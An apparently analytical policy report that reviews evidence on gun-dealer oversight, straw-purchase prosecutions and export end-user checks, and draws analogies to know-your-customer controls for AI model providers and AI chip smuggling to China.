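The best natural experiment comes from Badger Outdoors, the predecessor of Badger Guns. In the late 1990s the shop sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after sale. In May 1999 a local newspaper reported that police traced more crime guns to Badger Outdoors than to any other shop in the country. Within days the owners stopped selling the small, cheap handguns most popular with criminals.

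Webster and his colleagues counted the shop's guns that police recovered from someone other than the buyer within a year of sale. That number fell by 66 percent after the change, while other dealers in the area showed no similar drop. Recoveries of the shop's more expensive guns fell by 48 percent, although the shop had never promised to stop selling those. Webster infers that staff had become more careful about whom they sold to.

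Buyers might have taken their business to other shops, but the figures suggest that few did. An earlier analysis by the same team, which covered a shorter period, estimated that the shop's recently sold crime guns fell by 73 percent and the whole city's by 44 percent. If the shop had supplied 55 percent of the city's total, its own decline would account for a drop of

0.55 × 73 percent ≈ 40 percent.

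The city's total fell by slightly more than that, so other shops evidently did not make up the difference with new guns. Criminals could still have turned to older guns, stolen guns or private sellers, which this measure would not count.

In 2003 Congress restricted ATF's release of trace data, so the shop no longer risked another such headline. The number of its guns with signs of a straw purchase then rose by 203 percent, which reversed the earlier 66 percent fall and returned the number to about its level before May 1999. Some of the original decline may have been chance, since a shop with the worst record in the country is likely to have a better one the next year, but chance does not easily explain why the number returned to its old level once the publicity stopped.

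In 2006 the owner gave up his licence after ATF took action, according to ScienceBlog. Badger Guns took over the business and sold Collins the pistol three years later.

### Stings and lawsuits

Chicago police took a more aggressive approach in 1998. Undercover officers posed as straw buyers or their companions and made it clear that the purchase was illegal. Many of the dealers they tested sold to them anyway, and the city then sued. Officials in Detroit and Gary, Indiana, also combined stings with lawsuits. The question here is what happened to the supply of guns once dealers knew that a customer might be a police officer.

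Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers on the supply*, measured the stings' effect with an interrupted time series. They tracked how many crime guns police recovered within a year of sale and checked whether the trend changed when the stings took place. They then compared the results with cities that had no stings. In Chicago the number fell abruptly by 46.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 30.5 to 58.6 percent). In Detroit it fell gradually. Gary had no significant change, but it is a much smaller city, where a real effect would be harder to detect. The comparison cities had no drop at the same time as Chicago or Detroit.

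The drop was abrupt, coincided with the crackdown and had no match elsewhere, which is fairly strong evidence that the crackdown worked in Chicago. Because the stings, lawsuits, prosecutions and publicity came together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The mixed results also mean that another city should not count on a drop of nearly half.

Many of New York City's crime guns came from shops in other states. In 2006 the city began suing out-of-state dealers who had come up in trafficking investigations and then failed an undercover test. Twenty-four settled and agreed to follow a set of sales practices under a court-appointed monitor. Webster obtained sales records from ten of the 24 and matched them with guns recovered by New York police. After the suits, the probability that New York police would recover a gun sold by one of these shops fell by 82 percent.

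This is one of the largest effects in these studies and probably the most overstated. The city chose these dealers for their bad records, so some improvement was likely anyway. The 14 dealers without records may also have improved less. If traffickers sent a gun to Baltimore because New York had become riskier, that would also count as a success. Still, a large effect would not be surprising, because a court-appointed monitor who checks a shop's practices for years is a much heavier intervention than a newspaper story.

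Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli also compared 54 cities in states with different laws. Gun trafficking within a state was lower where the state regulated dealers comprehensively and police oversaw them, by 64 percent according to Everytown Research's *Intrastate gun trafficking was 64 percent lower in places with strong gun*. This study is weaker than the others because it compared the cities at only one point in time. States that regulate dealers strictly also tend to have fewer guns, and the apparent benefit of giving police discretion over purchase permits disappeared once the researchers accounted for local gun ownership. The measure also leaves out guns from neighbouring states, where traffickers would go if local dealers became strict.

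### Were fewer criminals armed?

Webster has a stake in all of these findings. He led the studies, wrote an expert report for New York in its lawsuits, and charged Philadelphia $600 an hour. His stake does not make the results wrong, and several were peer-reviewed, but independent teams have done less to test whether pressure on dealers works. An independent study, *Licensed firearm dealers, legal compliance, and local homicide*, found more homicides near dealers who had broken the rules than near dealers in general. This fits Webster's view that a shop's practices matter, although lax shops may also open in places that are already violent.

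*The influence of firearm dealer openings and closings on local shootings* (Semenza, Silver and colleagues, 2025) measured shootings directly in more than 20,000 neighbourhoods of the 100 largest US cities from 2015 to 2022. Shootings rose in neighbourhoods where a dealer opened, and the increase was still present two and three years later. They did not fall significantly where a dealer closed. Guns that a shop has already sold remain in circulation after it closes, and its customers can go to another shop. The study does not separate careless dealers from careful ones, so it doesn't contradict the sting results, but it gives reason not to assume that closing a shop reduces violence.

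Most of Webster's studies count only new guns, and criminals mostly use older ones. In Pennsylvania, police recover the average crime gun seven years after its sale. Suppose a city's police recover 1,000 crime guns a year, of which 150 are less than a year old. If the number of new guns fell by as large a share as in Chicago, police would recover about 70 fewer guns, or 7 percent of the total. The drop would be smaller if some offenders used old guns instead. The effect would grow over several years, because guns kept out of the underground market one year cannot circulate there the next.

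Philadelphia's own lawsuit ended in May 2026. The former owners of two shops agreed never to sell guns again, the third shop filed for bankruptcy shortly before trial, and the city may recover up to $11.9 million from an insurer, according to the City of Philadelphia (2026). A city lawyer told KYW Newsradio that all three were now out of business, but *Philly lawsuit against gun shops over alleged straw purchases ends in settlement* reports that Delia's and Tanner's still trade under the same names with new owners, and that a shop called Tons of Guns leases the third site. If the problem was how the shops sold guns, new owners could fix it. But the settlements bind the old owners, whereas Webster had wanted a court to supervise Delia's gun sales for at least five years.

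### The industry's objections

Gun makers argue that criminals, not companies, are responsible for what criminals do. Noel Francisco, who represented Smith & Wesson at the Supreme Court, told the ABA Journal that his client makes a legal, constitutionally protected product that millions of Americans use. That is a good reason not to hold a company liable for every shooting with one of its guns. The argument is weaker when a shop ignored signs of a straw purchase, because the shop would then be held liable for its own conduct.

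Dealers also say that straw buyers deceive them. Lawyers for Badger Guns argued that Collins and Burton went out of their way to fool the clerk. The Philadelphia figures partly support dealers, since the city's own expert found no obvious signs in the purchases of 16 of the 27 straw buyers. A strict liability rule would punish a shop for all 27, while a negligence rule would cover only the 11 it should have caught. The negligence rule is fairer, but most straw buyers would still get through.

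A dealer that fears a lawsuit may also refuse lawful buyers. A married couple choosing a gun together, with one of them paying, can look much like a straw purchase. The studies on dealers report benefits from stricter shops, but none measured how many lawful buyers those shops turned away.

### From gun shops to AI providers

Only a few companies sell access to the most capable AI models, so a regulator could inspect each of them far more often than ATF inspects a gun shop. These providers also have better records. Tanner's could not tell its sales staff that police had traced a customer's earlier purchase, whereas an AI provider can automatically compare payment details and prompts across all its accounts. As with bulk gun buyers, know-your-customer duties should work best against large-scale customers, such as companies that distil a model through thousands of accounts. A hacker who needs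 only one account for one attack would probably be harder to catch, like a straw buyer who buys a single pistol.

The shops that changed their practices were established businesses within reach of American courts. Anthropic and OpenAI are too, but a transfer station in Beijing is not. Under the reasoning in the Mexico case, a developer that merely kept supplying a careless reseller would probably not be an accomplice to what the reseller's customers did. Lawmakers who want developers to supervise resellers would have to write that duty into law.

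Malware is harder to trace to an AI provider than a gun is to a shop. Researchers could measure the effect of the Chicago stings because police had recovered guns with serial numbers, and ATF could connect each gun to a shop and a date of sale. Malware normally carries no mark showing which model wrote it or whose account was used. Unless investigators find the attacker's files or the provider recognises its own traffic, nobody can work out which provider's customers do the most harm, so a study like the one in Chicago would be very hard to carry out.

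An AI provider can notice an attack in progress and close the account, whereas a gun dealer loses sight of a gun once the customer leaves and cannot take it back. Stricter controls on gun sales take years to reduce the number of guns in circulation, but a closed account stops working the same day. Open-weight models are closer to guns in this respect, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded copy, though the copy, unlike a gun, has no serial number.

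## Do prosecutions deter people who buy for someone else?

Even an alert gun dealer will miss straw buyers who give no sign of what they are doing, so the law threatens the buyers with prosecution too. That threat has probably deterred few of them, because the government catches so few. No study can directly measure how many straw purchases a prosecution prevents, because nobody knows how many take place. There is somewhat better evidence for limiting how many guns one person can buy.

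### Why the background check passes them

The background check on a gun sale covers only the person making the purchase. A better database of criminal records would not catch a friend, partner or paid stranger who buys for someone else, because, as the Justice Department notes, these straw buyers have no criminal history "by necessity".

ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, which covers investigations that agents opened between 2017 and 2021, shows a contrast between straw buyers and the people they buy for. About 37 percent of the traffickers whose background agents recorded had no known criminal activity, while 60 percent of the people who ended up with the guns had felony convictions. Of the women whom agents identified as traffickers, 72 percent were straw buyers.

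### From a lie on a form to a crime of its own

Before 2022, no federal law specifically banned straw purchases of guns. Prosecutors instead charged the buyer with lying on the purchase form, which carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *In triplicate please* (2018). The lie must be about a fact material to whether the sale is lawful.

Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, bought a pistol for his uncle and lied about who it was for. He argued that the lie made no difference because his uncle could lawfully own a gun. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in 2014, as JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds strict enforcement of gun ‘straw purchaser’ ban* (2014) reports. The decision makes cases easier to prove because a prosecutor has to show that the buyer lied about who the gun was for, but not that the buyer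 knew anything about the other person's record.

The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 made straw purchasing a separate crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2024), the new law applies only if the straw buyer knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the person they are buying for is barred from having a gun, plans to use it in a serious crime, or plans to pass it on to someone who is barred or plans such a crime. It would not cover Abramski's purchase, though the older law still does. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the straw buyer has reason to expect that the gun will be used in a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking, according to NSSF, the gun industry's trade association.

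Prosecutors have used the new law, but not on a scale that most straw buyers would notice. In the first 16 months they charged more than 250 people under the Act, 80 of them with straw purchasing, according to NCJA's *Feds charge 250 people under new law on gun trafficking*. Less than two years after the Act became law, the total had passed 500, a Justice Department figure that combines straw purchasing with a new trafficking offence. If the share of straw buyers stayed the same, about 160 of the 500 were charged with straw purchasing.

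### How often the government catches them

Straw buyers appeared in 3,305 of the ATF investigations, or 39.5 percent of those where agents could tell how the guns reached the illegal market. Their share rose from 38.1 percent in 2017 to 42.6 percent in 2021, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used*. The average straw-purchase case involved 11 guns, but the typical straw buyer probably buys fewer, because a ring that buys dozens of pistols is easier for ATF to find than someone who buys one for a boyfriend.

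Once ATF refers a suspect to prosecutors, punishment is fairly likely. Across all kinds of trafficking, 74 percent of the 5,826 people referred were indicted, and 92 percent of those indicted were convicted, so about two in three referrals ended in a conviction. But agents referred somebody in only 35 percent of investigations. Nationwide, they recommended charging 1,073 people with lying to a dealer, or roughly 215 for each year of cases.

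GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the federal background check denied 112,090 gun purchases in fiscal 2017, many of them by people who had lied about their eligibility. ATF referred about 12,700 of these denials to its field divisions, and by June 2018 federal prosecutors had brought 12 cases, or fewer than 1 for every 9,000 denials. Ten of the 13 states GAO asked did not investigate or prosecute denied buyers, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Finds Few Prosecutions of Those Denied Firearms Purchases* (2018).

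The GAO figure covers people who failed the check, so it isn't evidence about straw buyers, who pass it, though people often cite it that way. Prosecutors ignored most denials because, they told GAO, these cases take a lot of work and may do little for public safety compared with other gun cases, according to *Feds investigate few NICS denials, prosecute even less* (2018). The denied buyer has, after all, left the shop without a gun, but someone who lies, fails the check and hears nothing more has little reason not to send a friend next time.

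A straw buyer can make many purchases before being caught. The first person charged under the 2022 law, a 26-year-old from Laredo, Texas, had bought 231 handguns since 2020 and trafficked them to Mexico, according to NCJA's *How feds use new gun law to charge 31*. Police stopped him on the way to the border with 17 guns, and he received a severe sentence of seven years.

### Longer sentences or better odds of getting caught?

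Congress raised the maximum sentence by half, from 10 to 15 years. Suppose a straw buyer has a 1 in 200 chance of receiving a two-year sentence (both numbers are invented). Averaged over many purchases, each one costs

730 days ÷ 200 ≈ 3.7 days in prison.

Raising the sentence by half brings the expected punishment to 5.5 days, while raising the chance of conviction to 1 in 20 brings it to 36.5 days. By this calculation, a tenfold longer sentence would have the same effect as the higher chance of conviction, but it would be 20 years, which is above the normal maximum. When the chance of conviction is so low, there is much more room to raise it than to lengthen sentences.

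Few straw buyers are likely to make this calculation. ATF's *Don't Lie for the Other Guy*, the page for a publicity campaign it has run with NSSF since 2000, says that people with addictions or desperate money problems find the offer irresistible "even if they understand the risks". The prospect of a sentence next year may do little to deter someone who needs cash tonight. In July 2025 federal prosecutors reported an average of 507 days from an ATF referral to a sentence or acquittal, according to TRAC, which compiles federal court records. That average covers all ATF cases and excludes the time before the referral.

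None of these sources measures whether the 2022 penalties reduced straw purchases. Comparing the years before and after would mislead, because American gun violence was already falling from its pandemic peak. The sentences judges impose also matter more than the maximums. ATF's *Summary and Conclusions* reports that, of the trafficking defendants sent to prison in ATF's earlier cases, about 35 percent got two years or less and 78 percent got six years or less. The old 10-year limit therefore did not often constrain judges. Congress asked the US Sentencing Commission to review its guidelines for straw buyers without serious records, and that review could affect ordinary cases more than the new maximum does.

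### Telling buyers that someone is watching

If straw buyers underestimate the risk, a warning might deter them without more prosecutions. Greg Ridgeway and colleagues tested this in *Intervening in Gun Markets* (2011), in two Los Angeles police districts where many guns bought by residents later turned up in crimes. From August 2007, people who bought a gun there on an odd-numbered day received a letter during California's 10-day waiting period, before they could collect the gun. The letter told them that the authorities had a record of the purchase. It also warned that the city would prosecute them if they passed the gun on without the proper form and someone used it in a crime, according to CrimeSolutions' *Targeted Gun Law Messaging*, a US government review of the trial. Buyers could not have chosen their day to avoid the letter, so those who were sent it should have been much like those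 who weren't.

The team compared 878 buyers who got the letter with 1,242 who didn't.

| Outcome | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Guns reported stolen per 1,000 guns per year | 18 | 7 |
| Legal transfers to a new owner | No detectable difference | |
| Guns later recovered in crime | No detectable difference | |

The letter evidently changed behaviour, but it is hard to say whether for the better. Some honest owners may have reported real thefts that they would otherwise have ignored. But a straw buyer who has just learned that police can trace the gun also has a good reason to report it stolen. If that explains the extra reports, the letter led straw buyers to protect themselves and kept no guns from criminals. The difference also rests on few reports. Roughly 17 people in the letter group (about 1.9 percent) and 12 of the others (about 1.0 percent) reported a theft.

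The follow-up lasted between 6 and 23 months, and many guns take years to turn up in a crime, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Los Angeles later sent letters to handgun buyers across the city, from January 2013 to September 2015. RAND's *Disrupting Gun Transfers* (2018) was meant to measure the letters' effect but could not, because state and federal agencies never supplied the records of individual guns they had promised, and RAND found no combination of other cities that matched Los Angeles closely enough for a fair comparison. The city stopped sending the letters, though at $1.13 to $1.85 each, even a tiny effect would have been worth the money.

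In 680 of its trafficking cases, ATF agents served the suspect with a letter about straw purchasing, which warns them and makes it easier to prove later that they knew the law. Agents closed 540 of these cases without referring anyone for prosecution. Such closures don't prove that the warnings worked, because the suspect may have carried on after agents stopped investigating. ATF's *Investigation, Interdiction, and Deterrence Techniques* nevertheless treats them as proof that warnings and similar measures work.

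A trial in New York supports the same conclusion as the Los Angeles one, though it dealt with people who might shoot someone rather than people who might buy for someone else. *Can Gun Violence be Deterred at Low Cost?* (Aboaba and Chalfin, 2024) found that meetings at which officials warned high-risk parolees of the penalties and offered them help did not reduce gun violence, although parole violations fell by 15 percent.

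### One gun a month

A limit on quantity does not require anyone to work out who is lying. In July 1993 Virginia, then a major source of guns for criminals in the north-east, limited buyers to one handgun a month. At that rate the man from Laredo would have needed more than 19 years to buy his 231 handguns. To get that many within a year, a trafficker would have had to recruit and pay 20 people and trust them all to keep quiet.

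Weil and Knox, in *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, examined 14,606 traced guns bought before and after the limit. The Virginian-Pilot reported that Virginia's share of the guns police seized in New York, New Jersey and other north-eastern states fell from 35 percent to 16 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop among thousands of guns.

Weil and Knox measured Virginia's share of trafficked guns from south-eastern states, which would fall whether traffickers gave up or bought guns in Georgia instead. The table starts with 100 trafficked guns and shows what happens to that share if all the traffickers stop and if they all switch to other states.

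| Source of the guns | Before the limit | If all the lost trade moved | If all the lost trade vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 35 | 16 | 12 |
| Other south-eastern states | 65 | 84 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| Virginia's share | 35% | 16% | 16% |

The same result is therefore consistent with no reduction or with a reduction of nearly a quarter. Weil's comment that traffickers now had to go elsewhere suggests that at least some of the trafficking moved. He and Knox worked for a gun-control group, and an official of the National Rifle Association, which had lobbied against the limit, called the study "bogus", according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Study Shows State Law Is Disruptive to Gun-Trafficking* (1995). But the tracing data came from ATF, and the drop is too large to dismiss because of who reported it. The drop is good evidence that a limit makes the place that adopts it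 less useful to bulk buyers.

### Permits

Some states require a police permit to buy a handgun, and applicants often have to apply in person and give fingerprints. A straw buyer with a clean record can get a permit, but applying takes time and means dealing with the police, which may put off someone who agreed to help for quick cash.

A comparison of all 50 states between 2006 and 2016 found that in-state sales supplied a smaller share of crime guns in states that required a permit. Like Virginia's figure, this measures where the guns came from, not how many there were. Changes to the law in two states provide a more direct test. Missouri abolished its handgun permit in 2007, and Webster and his colleagues estimated that gun homicides then rose by roughly a quarter. Connecticut introduced a permit in 1995, and Webster's team estimated that gun homicides over the next decade were 40 percent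 lower than they would have been without it.

Those are big effects for a paperwork requirement, and we are cautious about them. Each estimate depends on guessing what would have happened in a single state without the change. Permits also screen out barred buyers who might otherwise have bought privately, so even if homicides did fall, straw purchases may not have.

### Rented identities and shared accounts

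A person paid to pass an AI provider's identity check for someone else plays the same role as a straw buyer of guns, and the provider sees even less of the sign-up than a gun dealer sees of the sale. ATF lists a companion coaching the buyer as a warning sign for dealers, but a selfie check doesn't show who is standing behind the phone.

The threat of prison is also weaker. An American gun buyer signs a federal form and usually lives within reach of the police, whereas many of the people recruited to verify AI accounts live in poor countries and have broken only a company's terms. A new law could make it a crime to lie about who will use an account, but the Abramski rule would be a bad model because people often open AI accounts for others, such as their employees or the users of an application they have built. The 2022 offence would fit better, because it applies only when the buyer has reason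 to believe that the real user is barred or plans a serious crime.

After sign-up, however, a provider can see far more than a gun dealer can after a sale. It can see a new account jump to maximum usage on its first day, or log in from five cities at once. By contrast, of the trafficked guns that ATF traced to a buyer and could date, police had recovered 39 percent within a year of sale and 58 percent within three years, and most trafficked guns were never traced and dated. The Los Angeles letters may also have encouraged buyers to use theft as an excuse, and a gun owner's report of a theft is hard to disprove. If an account holder claims that someone hijacked the account, the provider can check the login records, which may show that strangers had used it from the start.

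This makes the most discouraging part of the gun evidence, the low chance of getting caught, less of a concern. But AI straw buyers may still not be deterred, because they lose so little if they are caught. The provider closes the account, but the recruit has already been paid and probably never wanted to use the model.

Quantity limits suit AI models less well than handguns. Virginia's limit of one handgun a month inconvenienced few honest people, since hardly anyone needs more. But honest programmers can use a model as heavily as distillers do. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges a day, so a cap low enough to force the operators to recruit many more people would also have stopped busy programmers partway through the workday. A provider could apply a low cap only to new accounts and raise it as they build a normal history. That would slow down a seller who has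 to replace closed accounts every few days.

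## Does verifying the end user stop exported goods from being diverted?

Checks on end users have stopped some shipments, but restricted goods still reach Russia and China in large quantities, usually at a higher price. End-user verification means checking, before or after export, who will use an item and for what. Front companies, like the straw buyers gun dealers face, have their paperwork in order but buy for someone else. Most of the evidence covers the checks together with the bans they enforce, because their effects are hard to separate.

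### What an exporter has to do

Suppose an American distributor gets an order for 500 Nvidia H100 chips from a young company in Malaysia. The distributor first classifies the chip by finding its entry on the Commerce Department's control list. Chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more fall under the strictest entry for AI chips, and the H100 scores more than three times that. The distributor then checks everyone involved in the sale against government lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive American goods.

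The distributor would normally also ask for an end-user statement, in which the customer says who will use the chips, where and for what, and promises not to pass them on. A customer can invent these answers as easily as the stated purpose of a bank account. The statement is still useful because prosecutors can charge a customer who lies on it, as they can with the form that gun buyers sign.

*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires exporters to decide whether an order has any red flags, meaning suspicious circumstances. Examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers, and a freight company named as the final destination. An exporter that sees a red flag must ask questions, and if it can't find an innocent explanation, it should hold the sale or consult BIS. If it sees none, it can generally take the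 customer's word and has no duty to investigate further.

An exporter can't escape this duty by deliberately ignoring facts. The export rules define knowledge broadly, to include "conscious disregard" and "willful avoidance" of facts, as quoted on NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog. If the distributor's sales staff told customers not to mention where the chips were going, the rules would treat the company much as if it had known. A clerk who simply didn't think to ask would be in a better position.

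Exporters who do everything right still have no guarantee of legal protection. A 2004 BIS proposal, published by GovInfo, would have given a safe harbour to exporters who followed set steps. It would also have deleted a sentence saying that the guidance "does not change or interpret" the rules. That sentence is still in the guidance, so BIS evidently never adopted the proposal as written.

The last step is the licence, which the distributor needs for almost any such order to Malaysia under the November 2026 rule on data centres. Before that rule, it needed one only if it knew, in this broad sense, that the chips were going on to China or to a company based there. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. Officials may visit the customer before they decide (a pre-licence check), and may also do so after delivery to see whether the goods are where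 they should be (a post-shipment verification).

### The rule on half-owned companies

For years, a company on the Entity List could get round the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which covered any company at least half owned by one or more listed parties, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). If two listed companies owned 30 and 25 percent of a chip designer, exports to the designer would need a licence even though neither owner controlled it and it was not itself listed. An exporter who knew that a listed company owned part of a customer, but not how much, had to find out or apply for a licence.

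The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, exporters can again sell to many unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies.

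BIS estimated that suspending the rule for one year would spare exporters about 245 licence applications, according to Thomson Reuters. That is less than 1 percent of the applications BIS receives, but it probably understates how many sales the rule would affect, because many exporters would drop a customer covered by the rule rather than apply for a licence. The estimate also leaves out most of the work of complying, which is checking the ownership of every foreign customer to find the few that the rule covers.

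### What inspectors find

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* lists 1,840 completed end-use checks in 73 countries that year. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump* lists 1,030 in 49 countries four years earlier. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment. The other 97 percent came after the goods had shipped, so an inspector who found a problem could only try to prevent later sales.

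Inspectors rate a check unfavourable if they see signs of misuse or diversion, and unverified if they can't complete it. The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defence goods, and counts both results as unfavourable.

| Programme and fiscal year | Checks completed | Unfavourable or unverified |
|---|---|---|
| BIS, checks related to Russia and Belarus, 2022 and 2023 | 676 | 20% |
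| Blue Lantern, 2019 | Not given | More than 40% |
| Blue Lantern, 2024 | 341 | More than a third |
| Blue Lantern, 2025 | More than 350 | 27% |

The BIS row comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). The Blue Lantern rows come from three summaries by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg: *Defense Export End Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* and *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

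BIS told the auditors that its 20 percent rate of bad results shows that its checks are effective. The rate shows that inspectors find problems, but it is a poor measure of how much diversion takes place. Officials choose shipments that look suspicious, so the rate among all shipments is presumably lower. Of the 132 bad results, 94 were unverified, meaning that the inspector could not find the company, get into the building or account for the goods. The most common problem in Blue Lantern's 2025 cases was also a refusal to cooperate. Some of these companies had probably diverted the goods, while others may just not have wanted a visit from a foreign official.

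A favourable rating means only that the goods were there on the day of the visit, and someone could move them the following week. The fall in Blue Lantern's rate of unfavourable ratings could mean that buyers are behaving better or that officials chose less suspicious cases to check.

### How BIS chooses its targets, and how few people do the checking

The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who chose the Russia-related checks and found that each worked differently. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say they used the agency's list of priorities, and one was not familiar with it. The specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack."

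A second audit covers China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 642 post-shipment verifications against 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, about one for every 14,600 exports. In its reply to the Russia audit, BIS fairly objected to this kind of comparison because most exports, such as farm goods, are outside its authority or carry little risk. But even if only 1 export in 100 to China warranted a visit, BIS would have visited fewer than 1 in 140 of those.

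Verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 the next year. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would restrict companies whose governments kept blocking its inspectors, and China then let more inspectors in. China also ended its pandemic travel restrictions that winter, so the threat may explain only part of the increase. The policy is still sensible, because it gives companies that want American goods a reason to press their own governments to allow inspections.

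Of the 642 checks that BIS had approved, specialists had left 99 open on the computer system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. In the Russia audit, specialists promptly added 26 of the 94 unverified cases to the internal watch list, but they took up to 706 days to add others and never added 15. During those delays, a company that had failed a check could apply for another licence without the extra scrutiny the list is meant to trigger.

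BIS had 11 posts for export control officers abroad in October 2024, and no officer covered most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere, according to GAO. Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove cited the same number at a hearing, where the head of export enforcement said new money would pay for more officers, Lokmat Times reported. If 11 officers did the reported 88 percent of checks in fiscal 2025, each did almost 150, or about three a week, while also organising events and dealing with foreign governments. BIS as a whole had gained 182 positions since 2013, but 104 of them went to a new office outside its traditional export work, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

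Where BIS has no officer, it sends agents from the United States on two-week trips or asks a diplomat to do the check. Some of these diplomats are trade officers, whose main job is to promote American exports. GAO found that trade officers carried out 14 checks on gun exports in three years. In 11 of these, the officer also recruited foreign businesses for an American gun trade show, and in two cases signed up the customers they were inspecting. An AI provider whose sales team vetted its own largest customers would have a similar conflict of interest.

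### Goods rerouted to Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies barred exports of microchips, machine tools and other goods that Russia's arms industry needs. When a government bars a sale, the buyer may go without the goods, get them later or at a higher price, or get them as easily as before through another country.

Rerouting appeared quickly in the trade data. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply in 2022, especially exports of goods that sanctions barred from Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods critical to its weapons in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent less than before the sanctions.

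But that figure is in dollars, and Russia was paying more for each item. According to the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for controlled goods rose 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for other buyers of the same goods. China's sales of ball bearings to Russia grew 76 percent in value while the quantity fell 13 percent, so the average price roughly doubled.

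Price rises like these change how the Kyiv figure looks. Suppose that the average price of Russia's critical imports had risen by half by late 2023, which is an invented number. Spending 10 percent less would then buy

0.90 ÷ 1.50 = 60 percent

of the earlier quantity. So Russia may have lost a good deal more than 10 percent of its supplies. Some of the price rise could reflect a switch to better products, but the gap between Russia and other customers is too large for that to be a likely explanation for all of it.

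There is therefore a strong case that controls made the goods more expensive, and a reasonable case that they stopped some purchases. It is less clear how much exporters' own checks contributed. Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance* reports that a US Senate subcommittee called the chip industry's efforts "abjectly lacking". Some companies had made cursory checks on their customers and left the rest to distributors. Better checks might have made rerouting even harder, but nobody can tell from trade data how many shipments they would have caught.

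### AI chips smuggled to China

There is no similar trade series for AI chips because smugglers don't declare them correctly at customs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Controls would have stopped most of the trade if the low figure is right, but would largely have rerouted it if the high figure is.

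Prices again suggest that the controls have some effect. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for about 50 percent more than in the United States. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He would have had little reason to say this if DeepSeek could buy all the smuggled chips it wanted at a modest mark-up. Still, chips do reach even buyers on American blacklists, whom screening by name is supposed to catch. Yang (2026) reports such purchases in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*.

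Criminal cases show how the go-betweens work. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any property, to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the charges, 400 chips arrived, but American authorities disrupted two later shipments. A month later prosecutors in Texas announced that a businessman had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Workers in the scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

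The intercepted shipments are the clearest evidence that enforcement stops any diversion. But the buyers may have found the same chips elsewhere, and these cases resulted from investigations rather than routine end-user checks.

The largest case, from March 2026, is against three men accused of diverting American AI servers to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security values the servers at $2.5 billion and says the scheme ran through front companies in Southeast Asia. One defendant was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, the American company that made the servers. At a rough price of $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. If the charges are true, the low end of CNAS's range is probably too low, although the two figures don't cover the same period.

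The case also shows that know-your-customer rules depend on the seller wanting to find out who the customer is. If a senior executive helps to hide the buyer, the red flags reach someone who has a reason to ignore them, and better customer checks would not fix that.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought Nvidia chips on a huge scale for data centres. In 2024, US officials noticed what they called suspicious activity and feared that chips had gone on to restricted destinations, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). The officials asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Officials later inspected the company, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In February 2025, Singapore had opened its own inquiry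 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

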